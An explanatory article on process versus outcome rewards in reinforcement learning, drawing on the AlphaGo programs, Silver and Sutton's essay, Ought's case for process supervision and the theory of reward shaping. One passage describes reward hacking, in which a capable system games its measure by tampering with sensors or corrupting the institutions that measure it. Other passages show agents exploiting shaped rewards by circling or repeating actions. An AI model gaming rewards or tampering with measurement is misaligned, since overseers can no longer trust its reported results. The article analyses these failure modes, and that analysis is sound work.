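# Process reward versus outcome reward when a learned system surpasses human experts

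## What are process rewards and outcome rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes in ways that bring it more reward later. The program's designers decide what earns the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a win or a correct answer. A process reward is given for individual steps before anyone knows the final result, usually steps that experts consider good.

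Process rewards are attractive because a beginner learns more from a teacher who comments on every move than from a tally of wins and losses. People disagree about whether these rewards still help once the program plays, proves or plans better than the teacher. Some argue that the comments then limit the program, because even the best experts follow strategies with flaws they have not noticed. Others argue that people must keep judging the steps, because many important tasks do not produce a result soon enough to learn from, and a system rewarded for a measured result may find ways to fake it.

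### A program learning Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For a program learning Go, a position on the board is a state $s$ and a move is an action $a$, in the field's usual notation, which Bista (2026) also uses in *Reinforcement Learning*. The program's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing moves, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it plays $a$ in $s$. The reward is a single number, however complicated the game. On this simple basis, Silver (2015) equated reinforcement learning with artificial intelligence as a whole in the lecture slides *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

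Designers can start with imitation learning, where they collect records of expert games and train the program to predict the expert's next move. The program gets no reward for winning, and a perfect imitator would reproduce the experts' errors along with their good moves. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did without any human games. Self-play determines where the games come from but not what earns the reward, since a panel of Go masters could score every move of a self-play game.

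Let $z$ be the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The value of a position is the result to expect from there if the program goes on playing by its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[z \mid s]$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the program first plays $a$ and then returns to its policy. The advantage of a move is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the program wins 50% of its games from some position but would win 60% by starting with a certain odd-looking move, that move has an advantage of 0.1.

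Now the two rewards. For a game of $T$ moves, the outcome reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = z$$

and the process reward is

$$R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h(s_t, a_t)$$

where $h(s_t,a_t)$ is the score that an overseer gives to move $a_t$ in position $s_t$ without waiting for the end of the game. The overseer is the person, or the person with AI help, whose judgement supplies the reward. The result $z$ appears nowhere in the second formula. If the overseer finds the odd-looking move ugly and scores it 0, and scores a familiar move 1, then (other scores being equal) training on the process reward favours the familiar move, although it wins less often. Designers can also add the two rewards together. When they add intermediate rewards to the final one to make learning faster, they call it reward shaping.

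### When the feedback arrives and where it comes from

People who contrast process rewards with outcome rewards tend to have in mind two differences that vary independently. The first is whether feedback arrives at each step or at the end. The second is whether it comes from somebody's judgement or from how things turned out.

| | From human judgement | From the world |
|---|---|---|
| **At each step** | A Go master scores every move | A video game awards points during play |
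| **At the end** | A rater gives a finished answer a thumbs-up | The rules of Go settle who won |

The thumbs-up causes the most confusion. Developers commonly train language models on ratings of this kind, as *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes. Such a rating is like an outcome reward in its timing, since it arrives when the answer is complete, but its source makes it more like the Go master's scores. It records what a person thought of the answer, not what happened to anyone who relied on it.

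People can also be a source of rewards from the world. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of a cake. An expert who reads a recipe and calls it promising is judging it before seeing the consequences, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Silver and Sutton count the eater's report as a "grounded" reward, one that arises from the environment, and they expect it to produce better recipes than the expert's opinion does. For them, whether the verdict comes before or after the consequences matters more than whether a human gives it.

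### Valid steps and conventional steps

Process rewards also differ in whether they are given for valid steps or conventional ones. The line of algebra that turns $2x = 6$ into $x = 3$ is valid because it follows from the rules, no matter who reads it. Experts play a standard opening in Go by convention, because it has served them well, and a stronger player may one day show it to be second-rate.

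An overseer can reward valid steps or conventional ones, but the worry about hidden flaws applies much more to rewarding conventional ones. No correct proof contains an invalid line, so a reward that only penalises invalid lines cannot steer a program away from a correct proof, whereas one that penalises unfamiliar openings in a game can easily steer it away from a win. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used a formal proving system as its verifier, meaning software that checks proofs mechanically. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Although validity was strictly required throughout, it ended up proving theorems in a way quite unlike theirs.

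The drawback is that a step can be valid without being useful, as when correct algebra brings a solver no closer to the answer. An overseer who wants to reward *progress* has to estimate which steps are likely to lead to the answer, and that estimate can be wrong. The same distinction applies to process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. Their scores may reflect whether a step is correct or how promising it is, depending on which of these their training rewards.

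The rules of Go forbid very few moves, so judging a move nearly always means judging its promise, or how likely it is to help win the game. The usual signs of promise can mislead. According to a page from the Future of Life Institute, the moves of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, sometimes had little to do with conventional aims such as taking territory. The purpose of a move often became clear only later in the game.

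### The claim that human prejudgement sets a ceiling

The best-known argument against human judgement as a source of reward appears in an essay by David Silver, who had a large part in AlphaGo and its successors, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They define human prejudgement as an expert deciding whether an action is good, or picking the best of several, "in absence of their consequences". Relying on it, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot find better strategies that the human rater underappreciates.

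Later, the essay drops the word "usually" and claims that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That is a much stronger claim, and the essay's own reasoning does not support it. A rater may recognise a good idea that she could never have produced. If so, agents are limited by what raters can appreciate, which may go well beyond what raters know or can do.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent that learned to reason from human thoughts and expert answers might have explained a physical problem in animist terms 5,000 years ago, theistic terms 1,000 years ago and Newtonian terms 300 years ago. To get past each way of thinking, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. Without that contact with reality, they argue, an agent becomes an echo chamber of existing knowledge. This is a strong argument for experiments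 but a weaker one against human judgement, because the people who overthrew each theory had grown up with it and decided for themselves which experiments were worth running.

Silver and Sutton propose replacing the expert's verdict with measured quantities, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and tensile strength for a program that designs materials. They do not expect any single measurement to capture what a user wants, so they sketch a reward function, itself a neural network, that selects and combines measurements according to the user's goal. The user's reported satisfaction then corrects this function over time. Their scheme therefore still uses human feedback, but a small amount of it directs a large amount of learning from measurements.

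Sutton and Silver both carried the theme into 2026, mostly in a broader form. In a July talk covered by 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton urged researchers to let agents discover regularities instead of building in the ones people have found. He presented a design for this, called OaK, but conceded that it could not yet be built. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, his new company, Oak Lab, aims to make agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders*, the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence by the methods of DeepMind's game-playing programs. The valuation shows only what investors hope for.

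The restatement most relevant to rewards comes from Kahn, a journalist who explained Silver's position in January. He recalled a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake but that later proved a key to winning. Kahn suggested that human evaluators might have given such a move a thumbs-down. This is conjecture, but it clearly illustrates the mechanism that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

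### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the opposite recommendation in a 2022 post for Ought, a research organisation that was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They describe a spectrum from systems optimised as a whole for the final result to systems whose makers divide a task into parts that people can understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. If nobody can check how well something works by trying it, they argue, the remaining way to judge it is to ask whether it is "structurally the right thing to do". Engineers had this kind of reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since they could not practically launch thousands of telescopes and keep the best design.

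Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for forecasts several decades ahead, government policy, and research on making AI safe. Outcomes are quick and easy to measure for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. They argue that a field that can train only on outcomes will therefore get very good at these tasks and stay poor at the others. Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and collecting human demonstrations and feedback on those. For instance, a review of the evidence on iron supplements becomes a series of small questions about each study: whether it was a randomised trial, whether its subjects resembled the person asking, and how high the risk of bias was. Most of these criteria are well-argued conventions, in the sense above,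 and Stuhlmüller and Byun say their own example is far from a great process.

Their other argument concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Nobody can fully specify a long-term objective, so designers use stand-ins that do not completely separate what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system will raise the measurement in the easiest way it can, which might include tampering with the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the measuring. People have a chance of avoiding this if they understand what each component does and why.

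The two camps agree on a surprising amount. Ought's example is a business adviser. The outcome-based version trains on returns and learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor assisted by AI tools. The other camp draws nearly the same contrast, between grounded reward and human prejudgement, but recommends the opposite choice. Stuhlmüller and Byun even grant that training a whole system for one metric will almost always improve it on that metric, and that the more structured systems lost in computer vision and language. They base their case on tasks that have no adequate metric, and on the danger of optimising hard for an inadequate one.

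However, Ought's terms do not quite match Silver and Sutton's. Ought counts learning whatever leads to highly rated final answers as a move towards outcomes. Silver and Sutton count an expert's rating of an answer as prejudgement, no matter when the expert gives it. Their real disagreement with Ought is about measurements. Silver and Sutton see "no shortage of grounded signals", including profit and likes, which a reader of Ought's post would take as prime examples of numbers that a clever system can game. They reply that users can correct a bad reward as its effects appear, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

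### What the ceiling argument assumes

Taken apart, the argument for a ceiling needs three premises.

1. Experts' strategies have flaws that the experts have not noticed.
2. A reward based on the experts' judgement transmits those flaws to the program.
3. The final result does not share them.

In the notation of the Go example, an expert's judgement is flawed wherever $h(s,a) > h(s,b)$ although $Q^\pi(s,a) < Q^\pi(s,b)$, meaning that the expert prefers move $a$ but move $b$ wins more often. The superscript $\pi$ matters because how good a move is depends on who plays the rest of the game. A daring invasion may be a blunder for a human master, who cannot calculate the fight that follows, but an excellent move for a program that can. The master's low score would then be right for human play and wrong for the program's. So a judgement can become flawed merely because the program has improved,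 even if the expert made no mistake about human play.

An overseer's mistaken opinion does not always harm the program's play. The program may never reach the positions where the opinion is wrong, a reward for winning may outweigh it, or the overseer may change her score after watching the odd-looking move succeed a few times. The ceiling is "impenetrable" only if none of these happens.

Go suits outcome rewards about as well as any task could, because its rules define winning and the reward can therefore measure the goal exactly. A health assistant's users, by contrast, want to be healthy, but if its reward depends on their resting heart rate, a pill that slows the heart would raise the reward whether or not it made them healthier.

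## What happened in Go when a program stopped learning from human moves?

Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind built several versions of its Go program. The first learned to copy human moves before it learned from its own wins and losses. The last, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games and beat all the others. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that it was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But DeepMind also changed a good deal else between versions, so the wins alone don't show that this explanation is right.

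### AlphaGo began as an imitator

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the original AlphaGo in stages, beginning with imitation learning. They trained a neural network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online, to predict the human player's move. On positions it had not seen in training, the network predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best rival program.

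In the next stage a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. The team drew the opponent at random from a pool of these versions, so that the network would not merely learn to beat its latest self. The reward was zero for every move until the end of the game, then $+1$ for a win or $-1$ for a loss. (DeepMind's papers score a loss as $-1$ and not 0, which changes only the scale.) After each game the team adjusted the network's weights, $\rho$, for every move $a_t$ that it had played:

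$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the move. If the program won, $z_t$ is positive and every move it made becomes more likely. If it lost, every move becomes less likely, even the good ones, because the formula doesn't include anyone's opinion of individual moves. This is crude, but good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, so they become more likely over many games.

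The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator it had started from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained purely by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

AlphaGo also needed a way to tell who was winning in the middle of a game. The team first trained a second network for this on the human games, but it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on one position from each of 30 million games that the refined network had played against itself, which made the two errors nearly equal (0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones).

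The finished program, AlphaGo, still used the network trained to imitate human moves. During a game, AlphaGo examined possible continuations by tree search, and a network suggested which moves to examine first. The imitator did this better than the refined network, although the refined network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on results concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, a network trained on the refined network's games did better than one trained on the imitator's games. The best version of AlphaGo therefore combined that network with the imitator, and it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015.

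AlphaGo Lee, an improved version of similar design, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Commentators took move 37 of the second game for a mistake. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that DeepMind's engineers examined the algorithm and put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. If that estimate came from the imitation network, as seems likely, AlphaGo's search started with a very low probability for the move, based on human play, and chose it anyway because the positions it led to scored well. A bias towards human moves can make an unusual move harder to find without ruling it out, provided that the final choice is based on something other than human approval.

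### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, presented a version that started from random play. DeepMind gave it the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. All previous programs had also included the standard advice against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but DeepMind left this out.

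AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. It takes in the stones on the board and the recent history of the game and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each of 362 options, one for every point on the board and one for passing. The number $v$ estimates the result, from $-1$ for a certain loss to $+1$ for a certain win. Both are meaningless in an untrained network. Training improves them by repeating four steps.

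1. **Search.** Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play into the future until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the evaluation to update its scores for the moves that led there.
2. **Move.** The program turns the number of times the search tried each move into a set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and picks its move from these. They are the policy that actually plays the games.
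3. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, $z$.
4. **Training.** The program adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and $v$ comes closer to $z$, in the positions from recent games.

The search has to divide its simulations between moves that already look good and moves it has barely tried. At each point it follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and

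$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

is a bonus for exploration. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network first gave to the move, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. A move with a high $P$ gets early attention, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, so in a long search $Q$ decides. The program also adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, which gives every legal move some chance of a trial.

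Training then reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gave a position $v = 0.2$, a slight edge, and the program went on to lose, the term is $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If there are only three sensible moves, and the network gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the search gave them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the term is about 1.30. It would fall to about 0.90 if the network matched the search. The last term, with a small constant $c$, discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

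The network improves because the search usually picks much better moves than the network does alone. By learning to choose those moves without searching, the network gives the next search a better starting point. Game results correct the network's evaluations, since $v$ has to agree with who won. DeepMind let a new network take over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

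AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from more than wins and losses. It also had a detailed target for every move of every game. DeepMind took these targets from the program's own search instead of from people, and the search depended on the rules of Go and on forecasts trained against actual game results.

### The same network with two teachers

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. To find out what self-play had contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS. They used almost the same loss, but replaced the search probabilities with a target of 1 for the move the human played and 0 for all others. They then tested both networks on a separate set of professional games.

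| | Trained on human games | Self-taught for three days |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the professional's move** | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| **Error in forecasting who won** | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| **Playing strength at first** | Higher | Lower |
| **Playing strength after 24 hours of training** | Lower | Higher |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but it lost to the self-taught network within the first 24 hours of the latter's training. More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that the self-taught network was better at predicting the winner from positions in professional games. Calling every game even would give an error of 0.25, and the self-taught network improved on this by more than the network trained on human games did. (The main text in a draft of the paper reverses this result, contradicting its own table of errors.)

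Predicting human moves has some value as a measure of skill. In the 2016 work, small gains in prediction went with large gains in strength. But all the networks in that comparison were trained to imitate people, so getting better at Go was nearly the same as getting better at copying human moves. Once a network could learn from another source, it could get better at Go without getting better at predicting human moves.

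The self-taught network's first choice still matched the professional's in almost half of all positions. A larger, much stronger network, which DeepMind trained for 40 days, matched it in 51.3%. The network's size may explain the increase, but these figures give no sign that the program's play became steadily less human as it improved.

The experiment was also uneven, even though both programs used the same network. Most players on KGS are amateurs, so the imitator learned from weaker players than the professionals whose moves it had to predict. DeepMind gave the results of the human games only a hundredth of the usual weight in the imitator's loss, to keep the network from memorising them. Self-play can also supply new games for as long as the computers run, whereas a collection of human games is finite. A fairer imitator, trained on as many games by top professionals, would probably have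 taken longer to overtake, but it would still have had no way to learn that a popular move loses.

### Old corner sequences and new ones

Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, worked out over centuries. Joseki are the kind of convention that worries critics of human feedback, so what AlphaGo Zero did with them is relevant to that concern.

Silver and colleagues recorded when five well-known joseki, or standard corner sequences, first appeared during the three days of self-play. Nobody had shown the program any of them. After 10 hours, its most common corner sequence included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played an invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge, which is also common among professionals. It later found a variation that professionals had not known and played it instead.

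The sample games follow a similar course. At 3 hours, AlphaGo Zero chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. At 19 hours, its play showed some grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones would survive. By 70 hours, it was fighting several battles at once, in a game that White won by half a point. It learned ladders, which are capture sequences that can run right across the board, surprisingly late. Human players learn them near the beginning, and a teacher can explain them in a minute. Learning without people took the program extra time, though DeepMind had enough computing power to allow for it.

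Both sides of the argument can cite the corner sequences. A program that had never seen human play found many of the same moves, which is good evidence that those moves are sound and not merely traditional. It later favored other sequences over at least some of them, as we would expect if the claim about unnoticed flaws is right. But playing a sequence more often does not prove that it is better, and Silver and colleagues did not test the old corner sequences against the new ones with everything else held equal. Professionals did find the program's ideas persuasive enough to change their own play.

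### How much of the winning margin came from dropping human games?

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest previous program, by 89 games to 11.

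| Version | Human games in training | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo Fan** | At the start | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| **AlphaGo Lee** | At the start | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| **AlphaGo Master** | At the start | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| **AlphaGo Zero, 3 days** | None | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| **AlphaGo Zero, 40 days** | None | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of learning from people, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older kind of network. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four designs on the same self-play games. They expressed the differences in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Switching to the newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. In DeepMind's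 final tournament, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. These figures come from different tests, so one cannot simply subtract the design gains from that lead, but engineering clearly accounts for much of it.

AlphaGo Master makes a better comparison because it had the newer type of network and the same learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero. Besides starting from human games, Master differed in taking in handcrafted features, which are extra facts about a position that programmers chose to compute, and in using rollouts, quick simulated games that estimate who is ahead. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero also had a network twice as deep as the three-day run's, and DeepMind did not publish how long Master trained. Any of these could have contributed to the 89–11 score. To isolate the effect of the human games, DeepMind would have had to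 train two copies of AlphaGo Zero for equally long, one starting from random weights and one from the imitator's, and it did not report doing so.

Silver and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pure reinforcement learning ends up much stronger than "training on human expert data", though it takes a few more hours. This is well supported for a program that only trains on human data, as their imitator did. It is much less certain for a program that starts with human data and then learns from results. The human data may leave such a program with habits it never quite loses, or it may only save time.

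Master does show that a program that starts from human games can surpass human players. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, and the 3–0 victory over the world's top player that Scientific American reported came the same year. AlphaGo Lee had also surpassed the best humans, and it belonged to a family of programs whose search used suggestions from a network trained to copy amateurs. In both programs, wins and losses could override anything learned from the human games.

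### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's success might have depended on something specific to Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) described tests of a more general version, AlphaZero, on all three games. The researchers trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random play. To allow for draws, they had the network predict the expected result instead of the chance of a win.

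AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games.

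AlphaZero also found the common human chess openings without help and played them frequently. In shogi, it often played one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other, which it avoided from the first move.

Strong players and programmers wrote Stockfish's method of scoring positions by hand, so of all the programs in these matches, it came closest to having an expert's judgement built in. AlphaZero beat it while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. This suggests that AlphaZero's learned judgement was better, though the two programs also ran on different hardware and searched in different ways. Stockfish was still far stronger than any human, including the people who wrote its scoring criteria, because it combined those criteria with a very deep search.

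### Copying a move is different from earning a reward for it

None of these programs received a reward for playing moves that experts approved of. The original AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves and then received rewards only for winning. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation. Comparing the two therefore gives evidence about imitation learning, which applies to process rewards only by analogy.

Process rewards are less limiting than the analogy suggests. A program trained to imitate human moves gets credit only for the move that a person played, however good the alternatives. An overseer who scores each move can also reward good moves that she would never have found herself. She can judge the strange positions that the program reaches, which might never arise in a collection of human games. A program trained on her scores might therefore play much better than one trained on her moves.

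In another respect, a process reward could handicap a program more than human games did. The human games influenced AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master mainly at the beginning, and later training on results could undo that influence. A reward for approved moves would normally apply throughout training, so the program would keep losing reward for winning but ugly moves. None of the AlphaGo experiments trained a program this way.

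DeepMind could have tested the effect of human approval directly by training two copies of AlphaGo Zero with the same network, search and number of games, and giving one of them extra reward for moves that a panel of professionals liked. By varying the size of this bonus, it could have seen whether approval speeds up early learning, whether it lowers final strength, and at what size any harm begins. Because Go has exact results, the test would favour the copy trained without the bonus. Silver and his co-authors described their method as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Even in such games, people later found ways to beat strong self-taught programs.

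## How can a reward for human strategies hold back a stronger system?

Rewarding a program for moves that experts like can make it play worse, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when. A theorem from 1999 shows how to reward such moves without changing which policy is best.

### Three uses of human strategy

Designers can use human strategy as a target to imitate, as the basis for a bonus, or as a starting point. A program that learns by imitation adjusts its policy to reduce

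$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{human games}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

This quantity is smallest when the program plays each move exactly as often as people do, whether or not the move wins. Suppose 90% of experts choose a conventional line of play that wins 55% of games, and the rest choose a novel line that wins 62%. A perfect imitator chooses each line at the same rate and wins 55.7% of its games. More training on the same records can't improve on that. A program that always picks the experts' most popular move may well beat any one of them, because it avoids mistakes that only a few of them make, but it repeats every mistake that most of them share. Imitation alone therefore sets a ceiling, roughly at the level of the experts' common practice.

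Human strategy is much less restrictive as a starting point than as a reward. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal considered using demonstrations to prime a learner's first estimates of value, which ordinary reinforcement learning then corrects. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master similarly began with human games. Once such a program trains only on wins and losses, the policy that earns the most reward is the same as for a program that starts from random play. The program may still fail to find that policy, but the reward does not penalize it for departing from human strategy.

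A bonus for moves that experts regard as sound changes the program's objective. Whether this makes the program weaker depends on the size of the bonus.

### How small a bonus is enough?

Take the same two lines and suppose that the conventional one contains ten recognised moves and the novel one only four. The program earns 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and $\lambda$ for each recognised move. Its expected reward is then

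$$\text{conventional: } 0.55 + 10\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{novel: } 0.62 + 4\lambda$$

The conventional line gives a higher reward when $6\lambda > 0.07$, or when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0117. With a bonus of 0.012 per move, the reward is 0.670 for the conventional line and 0.668 for the novel one, so training favours the conventional line even though it wins less often.

A bonus of 0.012 can make the program prefer the conventional line, even though the reward for winning is 1. The program collects the bonus several times in every game, whereas the two lines differ by only 0.07 in their chance of winning. The bonus has to exceed the difference in winning chances divided by the difference in recognised moves. In a longer game, where the conventional line might contain 60 more recognised moves than the novel one, a bonus of 0.0012 would be enough.

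The same arithmetic limits the damage. Let $p^*$ be the winning rate of the policy that wins most often, and $n^*$ its average number of recognised moves. Let $p_b$ and $n_b$ be the same quantities for the policy that earns the most once the bonus is included. Since the second policy earns at least as much as the first,

$$p_b + \lambda n_b \ \geq\ p^* + \lambda n^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^* - p_b \ \leq\ \lambda\,(n_b - n^*)$$

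If no game can contain more than $N$ recognised moves, the bonus lowers the chance of winning by at most $\lambda N$. Keeping the total bonus below 0.01 per game limits the loss to at most one percentage point, but a bonus that small may not help a beginner learn much.

So a bonus added to the result doesn't produce the "impenetrable ceiling" that Silver and Sutton describe. With $\lambda = 0.012$, a novel line that won 70% of games would earn 0.748 and easily outscore the conventional one. The ceiling becomes impenetrable if the program is rewarded only for recognised moves. The conventional line then scores ten and the novel line four, even if the novel line wins every game.

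### Why the harm appears late

The novel line wins 62% of games only for a player who knows how to follow it up. A program that has just started playing it will misplay the later moves and might win only 40%. The table shows what happens as the program improves at the novel line, while the conventional line's win rate stays at 55% and the bonus stays at 0.012.

| Program's winning rate with the novel line | Line favoured by results alone | Novel line's reward with bonus (conventional: 0.670) | Line favoured with bonus |
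|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | Conventional | 0.448 | Conventional |
| **50%** | Conventional | 0.548 | Conventional |
| **58%** | Novel | 0.628 | Conventional |
| **62%** | Novel | 0.668 | Conventional |
| **65%** | Novel | 0.698 | Novel |

At 40% and 50%, the bonus and the results favour the same line. A designer who tests the bonus at this stage will probably find that it helps, because the program settles on sound moves sooner than it would from wins and losses alone. The two rewards favour different lines only after the program becomes better at the novel line than at the conventional one. By then the designer may have months of evidence that the bonus works.

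The bonus can also delay or prevent that moment, because the program has to practise the novel line to get better at it. Many learning programs try an option less often the worse it looks. Under one common rule, the program chooses each line with a probability proportional to $e^{R/0.1}$, where $R$ is the reward it expects from that line. When the novel line wins 40% of the time, a program using this rule plays it in about 18% of games if it learns from results alone, but in only about 10% with the bonus. The bonus therefore roughly halves the program's practice in the line that would eventually serve it better.

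### The bicycle that rode in circles

A bonus can also go wrong when its designers are right about every step. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They were right to encourage riding towards the goal, but the program earned the reward on the part of each circle that did so and lost nothing on the rest.

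Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a few positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other step earns −1. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right and a step back earn $(-1+3)+(-1)=1$ in total. An agent that moves back and forth for long enough therefore collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

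Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Similarly, a board-game program in a won position could delay the win to fit in more recognised moves. Rewarding each milestone only once removes the incentive to repeat it, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action earns the most reward. In the Go example, the bonus can favour the weaker line even if the program never repeats a move.

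### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen was presenting, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken there. The designer first chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to every state. In Go it could be a master's estimate of how promising a position is. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

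$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

in addition to its ordinary reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. For Go we can set $\gamma = 1$, since a win is worth the same whenever it comes. The bonus is then just the change in the master's estimate. A program that improves its position in her eyes gains, and if it later returns to a position she rated lower, it gives the gain back.

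Over a game of three moves, the bonuses add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every estimate in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping. For any number of moves $T$ and any discount factor,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

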